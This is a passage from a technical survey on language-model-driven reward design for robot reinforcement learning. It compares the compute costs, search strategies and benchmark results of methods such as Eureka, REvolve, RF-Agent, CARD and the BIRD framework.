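*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design), a code framework that runs different search methods on the same tasks with matched budgets. Its standard search has five rounds of eight candidates, so it trains 40 policies. Each training lasts 1 million steps, or 20 million on Assistax, a set of tasks in which a robot helps a person with things like eating or scratching an itch. The preprint gives these totals, some of them estimated from the speed of individual trainings:

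| Benchmark | Searches | Total hours | Hours per search | Steps per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 800 | 4,200 (CPU) | 5.3 | 40 million |
| MuJoCo | 400 | 1,400 (CPU) | 3.5 | 40 million |
| Assistax | 214 | 1,600 (GPU) | 7.5 | 800 million |
| HumanoidBench | 93 | 2,200 (GPU) | 24 | 40 million |

A CPU hour here appears to mean an hour on eight virtual processor cores. The first two averages are slightly low because they include searches with CARD, a method that trains far fewer policies.

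An Assistax search simulates 20 times as many steps as a HumanoidBench search but takes about a third of the GPU time. Assistax runs at roughly 30,000 steps per second and HumanoidBench at roughly 470. Much of the difference is probably because the whole training process on Assistax runs as one compiled program on the GPU. Step counts are therefore a poor guide to GPU time unless the simulator and the learner are the same.

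The roughly 1,500 searches made about 200,000 calls to language models and used about 2.2 billion tokens, or 1.5 million per search. At hypothetical prices of $3 per GPU hour and $5 per million tokens, an average search would cost about $71 for training and $7 for language model calls on HumanoidBench, and $22 and $7 on Assistax. On Meta-World, where training runs on CPUs, the language model calls could easily cost more than the training.

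The elapsed time of a search depends on how many trainings can run at once. The eight trainings in a round can run in parallel, so eight GPUs could finish a HumanoidBench search in about three hours, plus the time the language model takes. A search that revises one reward 40 times in a row would take the full 24 hours however many GPUs were available.

These totals leave out the searches run while developing the methods. The BIRD researchers tried 24 configurations of their own method on four tasks, with three to seven repetitions each, or about 400 more searches. Users of the finished method don't have to repeat these searches.

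### Rejecting rewards before training

Running a reward's code is the test that takes the least compute. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* that 17% of Eureka's programs failed to run. Generating such programs uses tokens, but no policy is trained on them.

Sun and colleagues' own method, CARD, is also meant to detect programs that run but reward the wrong behaviour. The language model writes one reward, and CARD trains a policy with it and stores some of the episodes. When the model revises the reward, CARD scores the stored episodes with the new version. If the successful episodes outrank the failed ones often enough (the threshold is 0.8), CARD trains a policy with the new reward. Otherwise it prompts the model to revise the reward again, listing the episodes that were ranked in the wrong order.

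If 8 of 40 rewards are good, a screen that rejects half of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones would reduce the number of policies trained from 40 to about 24. The search would still test nearly all the good rewards.

CARD ranks episodes by their average reward per step, because a successful episode often ends early and a failed one can collect more reward just by lasting longer. The hovering example shows why this matters, and also how the screen can go wrong. With 0.9 per step for being near the cube and a bonus of 50 for lifting it, two stored episodes might score:

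```
                          total            average per step
lift after 100 steps      90 + 50 = 140    1.4
hover for 1,000 steps     900              0.9
```

The lift ranks first by average, so the reward passes the screen, although the best policy under it is still to hover forever. Like the fitting procedure in R\*, the screen uses only recorded behaviour.

Sun and colleagues' printed formula also discounts the rewards before averaging them, which favours short episodes whenever the rewards are positive. A constant reward of 0.9 per step, with no bonus, would average 0.57 over 100 steps and 0.09 over 1,000. A program that follows the formula literally would pass this reward, although lifting the cube does not increase it.

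A good reward can also fail the screen. If the only stored successes are fast flicks of the cube, a reward that penalises fast movement may rank them below a slow failure. The screen can't be used until some policy has succeeded, because it needs successes to compare with failures.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, where it matched or beat the other automated methods. In one run of each, CARD used about 14,200 tokens per task and Eureka used 663,000. CARD used fewer tokens mostly because it made three requests to the language model, while Eureka made 96. The screen can have saved at most two trainings per run, because CARD always trains a policy with the first of its three rewards.

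The screen may be more valuable as a source of feedback. On a door-unlocking task, the model responded to the misordered episodes by adding a reward of 10 for completing the task, along with other changes, and the success rate rose sharply. Performance fell on all three tasks where the researchers removed this feedback.

In BIRD's comparison, CARD trained four policies per search while the other methods trained 40, so it used about a tenth of the environment steps. It performed worse, but by less than that gap would suggest. CARD used fewer steps because it writes one reward per round instead of eight. The screen contributed little to this reduction, since BIRD's version of it relies on a success signal that only Meta-World supplies and passes every reward on the MuJoCo tasks. The result is therefore better evidence that extra candidates bring diminishing returns than that screening is valuable.

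The BIRD researchers also tried a screen based on demonstrations, which checks that a reward function gives a scripted expert more reward than a policy that acts at random. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, so the share it would reject is probably below 0.5%. This test is very easy to pass, and the hovering reward would pass it too.

The demonstrations may have helped in another way, because the language model received the scores that each reward gave the expert. In one pair of configurations, removing the demonstrations made no difference to the average success rate. In another pair, the rate fell by 12 percentage points, but the error margins overlap.

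### Starting from an earlier policy

Every policy that Eureka trains has to learn from scratch how to move. ROSKA, the method in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, reuses the best policy from the previous round. It blends that policy's network weights with random ones:

```
starting weights = α × (best policy so far) + (1 − α) × (random weights)
```

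With α = 1, the new policy starts as an exact copy of the trained one. A fully trained network may adapt slowly to a reward for different behaviour, and the random part is meant to keep it adaptable. ROSKA sets α separately for each reward by Bayesian optimisation, using 12 short trials.

The best α depends on the task. These are fitness scores for three simulated robots, and the units differ between columns:

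| Share of old policy kept | Four-legged walker | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.25 | 7.24 | 9.56 |
| Half | 11.00 | 8.13 | 15.90 |
| All | 11.06 | 6.24 | 21.58 |
| Chosen by ROSKA | 12.07 | 9.10 | 24.34 |

Keeping the whole policy more than doubled the robot hand's score. For the humanoid, it did worse than starting from scratch, and results varied widely between runs.

The trials are expensive, though. The paper counts cost in epochs, each with the same number of simulated steps for every method:

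```
Eureka    5 rounds × 6 rewards × 3,000          = 90,000

ROSKA     first round    6 × 500 + 2,500        =  5,500
          later rounds   4 × (6 × 12 × 200      trials of α
                              + 6 × 300         more training for each reward
                              + 2,500)          the best one only

= 74,800
          total                                 = 80,300
```

ROSKA therefore uses 89% as much training as Eureka, and the trials of α account for 57,600 of its 80,300 epochs. With a fixed α, the same schedule would take 22,700 epochs. A ROSKA variant that used 56% as much training as Eureka still scored higher than Eureka on the robot hand (13.7 against 9.5) and about the same on the other two robots.

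The paper reports that ROSKA improves on Eureka's normalized score by an average of 95.3% over six tasks. Some of that improvement may come from longer training rather than better rewards. Eureka trains each policy for 3,000 epochs, whereas ROSKA's final policy can build on up to 15,000 epochs of training over five rounds. A fair test of the reward would use it to train a new policy from random weights.

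The reward could well fail such a test. An arm that has already learned to reach the cube may only need a reward for lifting it, but an untrained arm might never find the cube with the same reward. This matters to somebody who wants to reuse the reward, for example after changing the robot, but not to somebody who only wants the policy.

Reusing a policy can also distort the choice between rewards. A policy that has spent thousands of epochs learning one gait gives an advantage to new rewards that favour that gait. BIRD tested starting from the best policy so far, without ROSKA's blending, and found no clear benefit across its tasks.

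### Sharing experience between rewards

When a simulated arm pushes a cube, the reward function determines the score for the cube's movement but doesn't affect the movement itself. A search can therefore record a step once and score it under every candidate reward.

*LaRes* (2025), by several of the researchers behind R\*, is built on this idea. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, each reward in a population has its own agent, and all the agents learn from one shared store of experience, rescored under each agent's own reward. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions another policy chose. From time to time, the language model rewrites the weaker rewards using the best one, and their agents restart as copies of the best agent.

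LaRes also has to choose which agent acts in the simulator next, and does so by *Thompson sampling*. It draws one plausible performance value for each agent from the current estimates and picks the agent with the highest draw. This is usually an agent with good results, but sometimes one with few results, because its range of plausible values is wide.

Training a separate agent on each of eight rewards, for a million steps each, takes 8 million simulated steps. If all eight agents could learn as well from shared data as from their own, 1 million steps would be enough. Computing time would fall by less, because the search still has to update eight sets of networks. Sharing data helps most where steps are slow or expensive, as on a physical robot.

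In practice, shared data is unlikely to be as good as an agent's own. If the agent that collects most of the experience tends to hover next to the cube, the shared data contains few lifts, and an agent with a good lifting reward has little to learn from. BIRD includes an implementation of LaRes but didn't run it in the comparison, so it offers no matched test of LaRes against Eureka or ROSKA.

### Giving promising rewards more training

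Training every candidate for the same number of steps uses as much compute on hopeless rewards as on good ones. *ORSO* (2024) gives each candidate reward its own policy. It repeatedly picks one policy, trains it a little further, measures its performance on the task itself and updates its estimates. The estimates can include a confidence interval for each reward, which is wide when that reward's policy has had little training.

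Suppose that there are eight rewards, that a full training takes ten instalments, and that the search gives every reward two instalments before finishing only the best two:

```
train all eight fully             8 × 10         = 80 instalments
two each, then finish two         8 × 2 + 2 × 8  = 32 instalments
```

ORSO has no fixed cut-off like this one, so it can later select a reward it has passed over. But a reward that produces slow early progress is still at a disadvantage, especially if the task score records only success.

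Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, studied how far such early comparisons can be trusted. In their main task, a robot arm opens a cabinet. At several points in training, they made copies of the current policy, trained each copy briefly with one of three rewards and compared the results. While the policy was weak, the ranking was unstable or favoured a dense reward designed to get learning started. Later, a different reward won consistently. Longer trials revealed this sooner but used more computation.

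A search that eliminated rewards early could therefore have dropped the one that was best in the end. Using only the later reward would also have been a mistake, because policies trained on it from the start had a mean final score of 0.022, while those that first had a short warm-up on the dense reward reached 0.163. With a warm-up twice as long, the score was 0.089. Each score is a mean of eight runs that varied widely, all on one task, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that one schedule suits every set of rewards.

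The development runs in BIRD used a simpler way to save steps, stopping a training early based on the policy's reward under its own reward function. This cut a search from 24.8 million steps to 10.7 million with the same number of trainings. Performance showed no sign of getting worse, but the test had only three repetitions on each of four tasks. The rule could cut off a good policy, because an arm that has learned to hover and is about to discover lifting may look as if it has stopped improving.

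### Testing in stages

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, combine screening with short trainings. Their task is to steer a simulated robot through a crowd of up to 20 people, and their search tests rewards in three stages:

1. The language model evolves eight rewards over ten generations without any policy training. Each reward ranks recorded episodes, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and one based on success, progress and collisions. A generation takes minutes on an ordinary processor.
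2. The search trains a small policy for 8,000 updates under each reward and shows the results to the model, which revises the reward. This happens 16 times.
3. The search trains full-sized policies for 10 million steps each, over three rounds.

According to the method description, all eight rewards go through the third stage, so the search would need 24 full trainings, less than a third of Eureka's usual 80. But Zhao and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that only a small subset reaches full training, which would make the number even lower.

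They measured how well the robot navigates with the best reward from each stage, when the people in the crowd move unpredictably:

| Reward | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-designed reward | 89.35% | 7.88% | 2.77% |
| After stage 1 | 90.11% | 7.60% | 2.60% |
| After stage 2 | 92.93% | 5.85% | 1.35% |
| After stage 3 | 93.22% | 4.47% | 2.31% |

The third stage almost certainly uses the most computation, but it raised success by only 0.3 percentage points, which is within the error margin. It mainly replaced some collisions with timeouts, which may be preferable in a crowd. A designer who cared only about success could have stopped after the second stage and saved most of the computation.

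Testing in stages works only if the rewards that score well in low-compute tests also score well in high-compute ones. As evidence that they do, Zhao and colleagues show that scores in the second and third stages have nearly identical distributions, but two tests can produce identical distributions and still rank the rewards in opposite orders. The improvement from stage to stage is better evidence, since it suggests that the low-compute tests led to rewards that also worked in full training.

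### Human time

Automated search is meant to save people work, but researchers usually compare methods by the number of training runs, steps or tokens they use. BIRD's cost records don't include human hours, and the comparisons for CARD, ROSKA and EvoNav don't include the time an expert would need for the same task. A saving in labour is plausible, but it hasn't been measured.

At the made-up prices above, a whole HumanoidBench search would cost less than a couple of hours of an engineer's salary in many places. Participants in Booth and colleagues' gridworld study tried about four rewards in an hour, so 40 rewards would take them ten hours. But a person who watches each policy may need far fewer than 40, and setting up the search also takes time. A proper comparison would give experts and a search the same task and simulator, and count all the hours of human work until the policies reached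 the same fitness.

Several kinds of work remain for people even when the search runs by itself:

- Simulator: somebody has to build it and make its variables available to the reward code. CARD also needs a description of the environment written as Python classes, which its developers adapted from earlier work. EvoNav needs a starting reward and 1,000 recorded trajectories.
- Task description: the BIRD researchers found that some of theirs were inaccurate. A search would have optimised for the wrong task without reporting an error.
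- Fitness: for Assistax, the same researchers defined their own score, the share of steps on which the tool is at its target and a condition on contact force holds.
- Inspection: in BIRD's study of human ratings, a model scored videos whose camera angle hid the outcome of the task. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the videos themselves, and then had to render them again.

Some supervision also goes unrecorded. The ROSKA paper reports that on harder tasks such as the humanoid, every reward in the first round could be unusable. The researchers then had to query the language model again until it produced one that worked.

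## Do more elaborate searches find better rewards?

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that a search like Eureka's, which revises only the best reward from each round, can settle on one idea too early and wastes the training spent on the rewards it drops.

Suppose one reward teaches the arm to flick the cube upwards, which works 30% of the time, and another teaches it to grip the cube, which works only 10% of the time because the arm lets go too soon. Eureka would keep the first reward and derive all later rewards from it. But flicking may never work more than 40% of the time, and the gripping reward might have needed only one more term. Eureka can also discard the better reward by chance, because training a single policy is a noisy test of a reward.

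However, when a search is limited to 80 policy trainings, keeping more rewards leaves fewer trainings for revising the best one, because some are used to revise weak ones.

### REvolve's islands

Hazra and colleagues divide the rewards into *islands*, groups that evolve mostly on their own. Their search works like this:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards. The search trains a policy under each and assigns each reward at random to one of 13 islands.
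2. To make a new reward, the search picks an island, favouring those with a high average fitness. It then picks one or two parents from that island, favouring the fitter ones.
3. Half the time, GPT-4 changes a single term of one parent (*mutation*). Otherwise it combines the best terms of two parents (crossover, which R\* also uses).
4. The search trains a policy under the new reward. The reward joins the island if its fitness is at least the island's average.
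5. From time to time, rewards move between islands, so a useful term can spread.

Each generation produces 16 new rewards, and the search runs for up to seven generations. The search adds a new reward to an island only if it doesn't lower the island's average fitness. If an island holds two rewards with fitness 0.2 and 0.6, the search adds a new reward with fitness 0.5, which Eureka would have discarded, and the average rises from 0.40 to 0.43.

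If each of the 16 rewards is equally likely to go to any of the 13 islands, an average of about eight islands start with one reward or none, which isn't enough for a crossover.

In the main version of REvolve, people watch pairs of videos and pick the better behaviour, and the Elo system from chess turns their choices into fitness scores. The same people also tick boxes for what was good or bad, and GPT-4 receives their answers. In an automatic version, a hand-written fitness formula replaces the human feedback.

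Hazra and colleagues tested both versions on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. REvolve beat Eureka on all three, whether both had human feedback or neither did. With human feedback, the final Elo ratings imply that people would prefer REvolve's policy to Eureka's in about 61% of pairs for driving, 54% for running and 60% for door opening. The team ran each method only twice, because one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs.

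The source of the feedback mattered too. For the running humanoid, giving Eureka human feedback raised its rating by 123 points, while replacing Eureka's search with REvolve's raised it by 80. In a further test on driving, mutation and crossover together beat crossover alone, which beat mutation alone. This result supports combining rewards but doesn't test the effect of the islands.

### RF-Agent's tree

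RF-Agent keeps every reward it has tried in a tree, where the branches below a reward are revisions of it. It decides which reward to revise next with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method known from game-playing programs. Starting at the top of the tree, the search repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest score until it reaches a reward with no revisions:

```
score = value + λ · ( √( 2 · ln(parent's visits + 1) / own visits ) + rating )
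```

The value is based on fitness, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The square root is large for branches that the search has rarely visited. The rating is the language model's own estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy, which helps early on, when nearly every policy has a fitness of zero. The number λ sets how much the search explores, and it shrinks as the search goes on. Leaving out the rating, two branches of a parent with 11 visits might score:

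```
                            λ = 0.5     λ = 0.1
A: value 0.9, 10 visits       1.25        0.97
B: value 0.5,  1 visit        1.61        0.72
```

The search would therefore try the neglected branch B early on, but return to A near the end.

The language model then revises the chosen reward. Besides changing its terms or weights, the model can borrow from the best rewards anywhere in the tree, review the chain of revisions that led to this reward, or write something unlike the rewards on other branches. After the policy training, the search works back up the tree, moving each reward's value towards that of its best revision, so a weak reward that led to a good one can be chosen more often. With an update rate of one half, a reward that scored 0.1 would rise to 0.4 if a revision of it scored 0.7.

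*RF-Agent* compares the method with Eureka and the automatic version of REvolve on seven Isaac Gym tasks, with 80 rewards per search. These are the average normalized scores with two language models:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| REvolve | 0.67 | 2.03 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 2.68 |

RF-Agent scored higher than Eureka with both models, but the choice of model mattered more than the choice of search. Giving Eureka the stronger model raised its score by 1.37, while replacing its search with RF-Agent's raised it by 1.07 with the weaker model and 0.68 with the stronger one.

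With GPT-4o, about 80% of RF-Agent's lead over Eureka comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The human-designed reward barely beats the sparse one there, which inflates the normalized scores. Without that task, RF-Agent leads by about 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 with GPT-4o. An elaborate search may therefore help a weaker model more, although two models and six tasks are limited evidence.

RF-Agent also did better than both competing methods on most of ten two-handed tasks, with 512 rewards per search and the weaker model. Replacing its selection rule with a greedy one, or with a fixed order of visiting the branches, greatly reduced performance on at least one of three tasks.

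*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a store of the five best rewards so far with three roles for the language model: inventing new structures, making careful improvements to the best reward, and recombining good rewards. The inventing role produces most of the candidates early on and none in the last round. R2E outperformed Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent on 14 tasks. In one test, allowing more variety by storing 16 rewards instead of five lowered the score of a four-legged walker from 7.26 to 3.84. Chang and colleagues explain that a larger store makes the search use worse rewards as parents.

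### Why separate papers can't settle it

Each of these papers reports that its own method wins, but the experiments differ in almost everything else. The table includes Reward Design Agent (RDA), the unsupervised method by Lee and colleagues:

| Method | Language model | Learner | Rewards per search | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | GPT-4 | PPO | 80 | benchmark's score |
| REvolve | GPT-4 Turbo | a form of deep Q-learning, or SAC | 112 | people, or a hand-written formula |
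| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o | PPO | 80 or 512 | benchmark's score |
| RDA | GPT-5 | SAC | 20 or 40 | a model that rates videos |

Even results for the same method on the same task differ between papers. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, Eureka scored 12.3 in RF-Agent's experiments with GPT-4o, against 8.6 for the human-designed reward. In R2E's experiments with Qwen3-Max, Eureka scored 4.9 and the human-designed reward 6.9. REvolve clearly beat Eureka in Hazra and colleagues' experiments but scored nearly the same as Eureka in RF-Agent's. Each group also ran the rival methods itself and had more reason to tune its own method.

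### Six methods under the same conditions

BIRD is designed to remove these differences. It describes every method as a list of settings, and methods that share a step run the same code for that step. For example, Eureka and RDA score rewards differently but use the same code to pick the highest-scoring one.

The main comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD and RDA on 21 simulated robot tasks: ten from Meta-World, five from MuJoCo, four from Assistax and two from HumanoidBench. Each method has BIRD's standard budget of five rounds of eight rewards, except that CARD trains only four policies. Within each benchmark, all methods use the same learner, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes every reward. The researchers ran each method ten times per task on Meta-World and MuJoCo, and five times per task on the other two.

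The supervised methods rank their candidates by task success on Meta-World and by return under the human-designed reward on the other 11 tasks. BIRD's final score on those 11 tasks is a separate measure, such as distance covered, so supervised methods usually don't have access to the exact score that determines their own ranking.

REvolve was the strongest of the six methods on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. Among the rest, no method consistently beat another by more than the error margins, and RF-Agent's large lead over Eureka did not reappear.

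One possible reason is that BIRD ran smaller versions of some methods. RF-Agent ran for five rounds instead of 11, which gave its search tree little time to grow. But REvolve was cut from 112 rewards to 40 and from 13 islands to three, and it still came first. Another possible reason is the stronger language model, since RF-Agent's lead was already smaller with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o-mini. BIRD didn't vary the main model, so its results can't confirm this. Claude Opus 5 may also have seen these public benchmarks in training.

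In BIRD, REvolve also gives the language model a simplified outline of the environment, while Eureka and RF-Agent supply the full source code. REvolve's first place could therefore be due to this difference rather than to its use of islands.

BIRD is a preprint and covers only robot control. Its researchers also did not try to minimise the number of trainings, so a method does not rank higher for finding a good reward with fewer.

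### Thirty design choices, one at a time

To find out which parts of a search matter, the BIRD researchers switched on 30 design choices in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever a choice applied. They used nine tasks, with five searches for each combination, and divided every change in score by the normal spread between runs. Only four choices clearly helped:

- Best checkpoint: the search judges the saved policy that earned the most under its own reward, not the one from the end of training. A policy can get worse late in training, and this choice needs no success signal to notice.
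- Summarised feedback: the language model receives a summary of the evaluation.
- Task success as fitness: the search ranks rewards by how often the robot succeeds.
- Four-turn history: the language model sees the last four turns of its conversation with the search when it writes the next reward.

Ranking by task success gives the search better information without making it more elaborate. The history does address part of the objection to Eureka, because it gives the model some memory of earlier attempts, but it does this without a population. The choices closest to REvolve's design, including keeping 16 surviving rewards and evolving rewards on two islands, had no clear benefit.

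A choice can have an average effect near zero and still help in some cases. For example, a choice that raised scores by 0.5 standard deviations on three tasks and lowered them by 0.25 on the other six would have an average effect of exactly zero. A choice may also work only in combination with others, or only in longer searches.

Existing methods had already nearly solved three of the six Meta-World tasks among the nine, so no design choice could have added much on those three. The researchers write that the nine include all four Meta-World tasks that existing methods had not nearly solved, but their list contains only three of them (drawer opening is missing).

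Some of the four successes may be luck. Even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would look helpful by chance, given the error margins.

### ERA-U and ERA-S

The BIRD researchers then combined simple choices into two new methods, ERA-U (unsupervised) and ERA-S (supervised). They started from RDA, which splits a task into subtasks, such as walking to a box and pushing it, and writes a reward with one term for each subtask. The model that judges the video frames rates each subtask separately and explains what went wrong. RDA then revises whichever reward has the highest average rating.

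ERA-U makes five additions:

- The language model describes its design in words before it writes the code, as in RF-Agent.
- The search uses the best checkpoint under the candidate's own reward.
- The judging model rates each policy twice, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1.
- The judging model sees numerical data about the robot's state as well as the images.
- The best reward so far stays in place until a new one beats it.

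The last addition prevents the search from building on a round that went badly, as Eureka can, and needs only one stored reward.

The researchers arrived at ERA-U by trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, where its success rate was 21 percentage points higher than RDA's. The configuration that ERA-U directly builds on was only 1 point ahead of RDA. The researchers then added the best-checkpoint rule, but they also stopped ending training runs early and raised the average search from 13.5 million steps to 40 million. It is therefore hard to tell which change produced the gain. RDA also had a full budget, so the comparison between ERA-U and RDA is fair.

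ERA-S is the same method with one setting changed so that it ranks rewards by the signal the other supervised methods use. The researchers did not tune it further.

To rank the methods, the researchers compared every run of one method with every run of another on the same task, counted the wins, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. The order at the top stayed the same when they excluded the four tasks used to develop ERA-U, or all seven tasks that played any part in development. ERA-S beat REvolve, and ERA-U beat RDA, by more than the error margins. The order of ERA-U and REvolve is less clear, because the researchers place ERA-U second overall but also write that it ranks above every supervised method except REvolve.

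A ranking by wins doesn't show how large the differences are, and the results for individual tasks are more mixed. On the 20 tasks that remain after excluding one that every method solves, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and ERA-U on three, and they tied on one. The highest average on each of the other seven came from RDA, REvolve, RF-Agent or Eureka.

As with ROSKA, extra training may explain part of the lead, because RDA, ERA-U and ERA-S start each new policy from the best one so far. By the fifth round, a policy can have had 5 million steps of training on most tasks, compared with 1 million for the other methods. This matters if the scores come from the policies trained during the search, as the per-task results suggest. The extra training could have contributed to ERA-S's lead over REvolve, although the test of 30 choices found no clear benefit from starting with the best policy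 so far. The extra training can't explain why ERA-U beat RDA.

Both ERA methods are more complex than Eureka, since they split the task into subtasks and use a second model to analyse the feedback, but neither uses islands, a tree or a population. The top two methods in BIRD both revise a single best reward, which is the approach Hazra and colleagues objected to.

### Many first attempts or many rounds?

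A search can divide a fixed number of candidates between first attempts and revisions. Ma and colleagues called their evolutionary search indispensable after a test in which two rounds of 16 candidates beat 32 first attempts. The BIRD researchers tested the same question more broadly, using Eureka's method on the ten Meta-World tasks.

Dividing 16 candidates into different numbers of rounds made little difference on seven of the ten tasks. On drawer opening, peg insertion, and picking up and placing an object, a single round of 16 did worst and more rounds did better. On pushing an object, more rounds tended to do worse, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

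The researchers compared Eureka's usual five rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 80, which Ma and colleagues had not done. The single round did slightly better, by 1 percentage point across all ten tasks and by 4 points across the three with the most room for improvement. Both differences are within or at the edge of the error margins. Making the rounds smaller or larger as the search went on also made little difference.

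The chance of a good first attempt could explain why revision helped with 16 candidates but not with 80. If one in twenty first attempts is good, 80 attempts will almost always include a good reward, but 16 will include one only 56% of the time. Revision would then help most when the budget is small, the task is hard or the model is weak. Ma and colleagues used an early version of GPT-4, and many of their tasks involved two robot hands, so their result and BIRD's could both be right.

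Searches with more rounds also did better in R2E's experiments. Chang and colleagues found that five rounds of eight candidates did better than three rounds of 16 on all three tasks they tested, although the shorter search had 20% more candidates in total. The success rate for spinning a pen was 75% with five rounds and 65% with three. On one of the other tasks, the difference was tiny.

BIRD's test may understate the differences because it scores a search by the highest success rate of any candidate at any checkpoint. With 80 candidates and up to 20 checkpoints each, the score is the highest of up to 1,600 success rates, some of them high by chance, which pushes every arrangement's score towards the ceiling.

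BIRD also measured how the rewards changed from round to round. It used EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores overall scale and potential-based shaping, to compare each round's best reward with the human-designed one. On Meta-World, Eureka's rewards were about 0.2 away, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and the average distance rose slightly over five rounds. But a reward doesn't have to resemble the human-designed one to train a good policy. Across the Meta-World tasks, the correlation between this distance and the policy's rank was only −0.08.

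## Do automatically found rewards train better policies than human ones?

A reward search can outperform every other search and still find a reward worse than a human-written one. BIRD doesn't show whether automatically found rewards train better policies than human ones, because no method in its comparison trains policies under the benchmark's own human-designed reward. On some tasks, the human-written reward also helps to choose the automatic ones. Direct comparisons come from papers that each introduce their own method, and the best known is Eureka's.

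### Eureka's 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with the benchmarks' human-written ones on nine tasks from Isaac Gym and 20 two-handed tasks, which together involved ten kinds of robot. They used PPO to train five new policies on each final reward.

The abstract states that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks. According to the results section, Eureka did at least as well as the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 of 29 in total. That is also 83%, so the abstract's figure includes ties. The human reward did better on the other five tasks.

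The abstract also gives an average improvement of 52%. This figure uses the normalized score, which divides a method's gain over the sparse reward by the human reward's gain. An average score of 1.52 would correspond to an improvement of 52%. Take a task where policies succeed 20% of the time with the sparse reward and 60% with the human reward. To score 1.52, Eureka needs a success rate of about 81%:

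```
(80.8 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 1.52
```

The success rate itself is then only about a third higher than the human reward's.

A few tasks can also account for most of the average. One of Eureka's rewards scored 11.98 on opening a cabinet. Ma and colleagues limited every score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because such outliers would otherwise dominate the average. Removing the limit for that one score would raise the average over 29 tasks by about 31 percentage points. Even with the limit, scoring 3 on eight tasks and matching the human reward on the other 21 would give an average improvement of 55%.

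Because of the lower limit, the score doesn't show how much worse a method does than the sparse reward. The formula can also understate a method's performance. It divides by the absolute difference between the human and sparse results, so if the human reward does worse than the sparse one, a method that exactly matches the human reward scores −1, which the limit raises to 0. The share of tasks won is easier to interpret than the 52%, but it doesn't show the size of the wins or losses.

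For the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's lead was statistically significant across 100 training runs per method, and that policies also learned faster with its rewards. These tests account for random variation in training under the chosen rewards, but they don't show how much the outcome would change if somebody repeated the searches.

Ma and colleagues ran five Eureka searches per task and, except in one internal test, report the best of the five. A search can go badly, so someone who runs Eureka once should expect a lower score on average. The fresh training runs at the end remove some of the luck from the search, but if the same runs also decide which of the five searches counts as best, a little luck remains.

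Eureka's reward also beat the human one on one task in a second simulator, MuJoCo, where a humanoid has to run. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward reached a speed of 7.68, about 30% faster than the 5.92 it reached with the human reward.

In one of the paper's demonstrations, a simulated hand spins a pen. Ma and colleagues first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained it further on a sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A policy trained with the same reward but without the first stage didn't complete a single full spin. All three policies used a Eureka reward, so the experiment shows how much the order of training matters but doesn't compare Eureka's reward with a human-designed one.

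### Who had the advantage?

The learner's settings suited the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Ma and colleagues suspect this is why learning was less smooth under Eureka's rewards.

Eureka, on the other hand, could propose up to 400 rewards per task and choose among them by the very score that later decided the comparison. The benefit of having so many attempts is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a person and a language model are equally good at writing rewards, and that the fitness of their rewards follows a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The best reward will then have an average fitness of about:

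```
1 attempt         40
4 attempts        50
80 attempts       64
400 attempts      70
```

A designer who stopped after four attempts would lose by 20 points to an equally skilled one who made 400. Eureka's candidates aren't independent, since most are revisions of earlier ones, and nobody recorded how many drafts the benchmarks' designers wrote. It may have been far more than four. But they had no reason to keep revising until the score stopped rising. A benchmark needs a reward that makes its task learnable, and designers may also care about things the score ignores, such as smooth movement.

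A fair test would give human experts the same number of policy training runs, the same records of each reward term and the same score to aim for as Eureka. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with the human reward as published, the sparse reward, and an adaptation of *Language to Rewards*, none of which gave a person the same resources.

The AutoRL experiments with wheeled robots, where an algorithm tuned the numbers in hand-written rewards, suggest that human rewards could do better with a larger tuning budget. Eureka's lead over the human rewards in its benchmarks would probably have been smaller if someone had tried 400 settings of their weights.

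The result also depends on who runs the experiment. Eureka beat the human-designed reward for turning an object with a robot hand in the RF-Agent experiments but lost to it in the R2E experiments. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, Eureka's average in the RF-Agent experiments was also well below that of the human rewards. Any claim that Eureka beats experts therefore applies only to a particular model, learner and budget.

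### Starting from the human reward

Engineers often already have a reward and want a better one. Ma and colleagues tested this case on several two-handed tasks by treating the human-designed reward as the result of Eureka's first round and continuing the search from there. This did better than both the human reward and an ordinary Eureka search on every task they tried.

Beating the human reward is less impressive when the search includes it, because Eureka returns the best reward from all rounds and can do worse than the human one only through noise. The procedure doesn't guarantee an improvement over an ordinary Eureka search, so that improvement must have come from something useful in the human reward, even on tasks where that reward trained poor policies.

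The kettle-pouring task gives an idea of what that was. The human reward succeeded 11% of the time, and the best revision after one round succeeded 91% of the time. Slightly condensed, the human reward is:

```
reward  = 1 − (right fingertips to kettle handle)
            − (left fingertips to bucket handle)
            + pouring, if both sums are below 0.7

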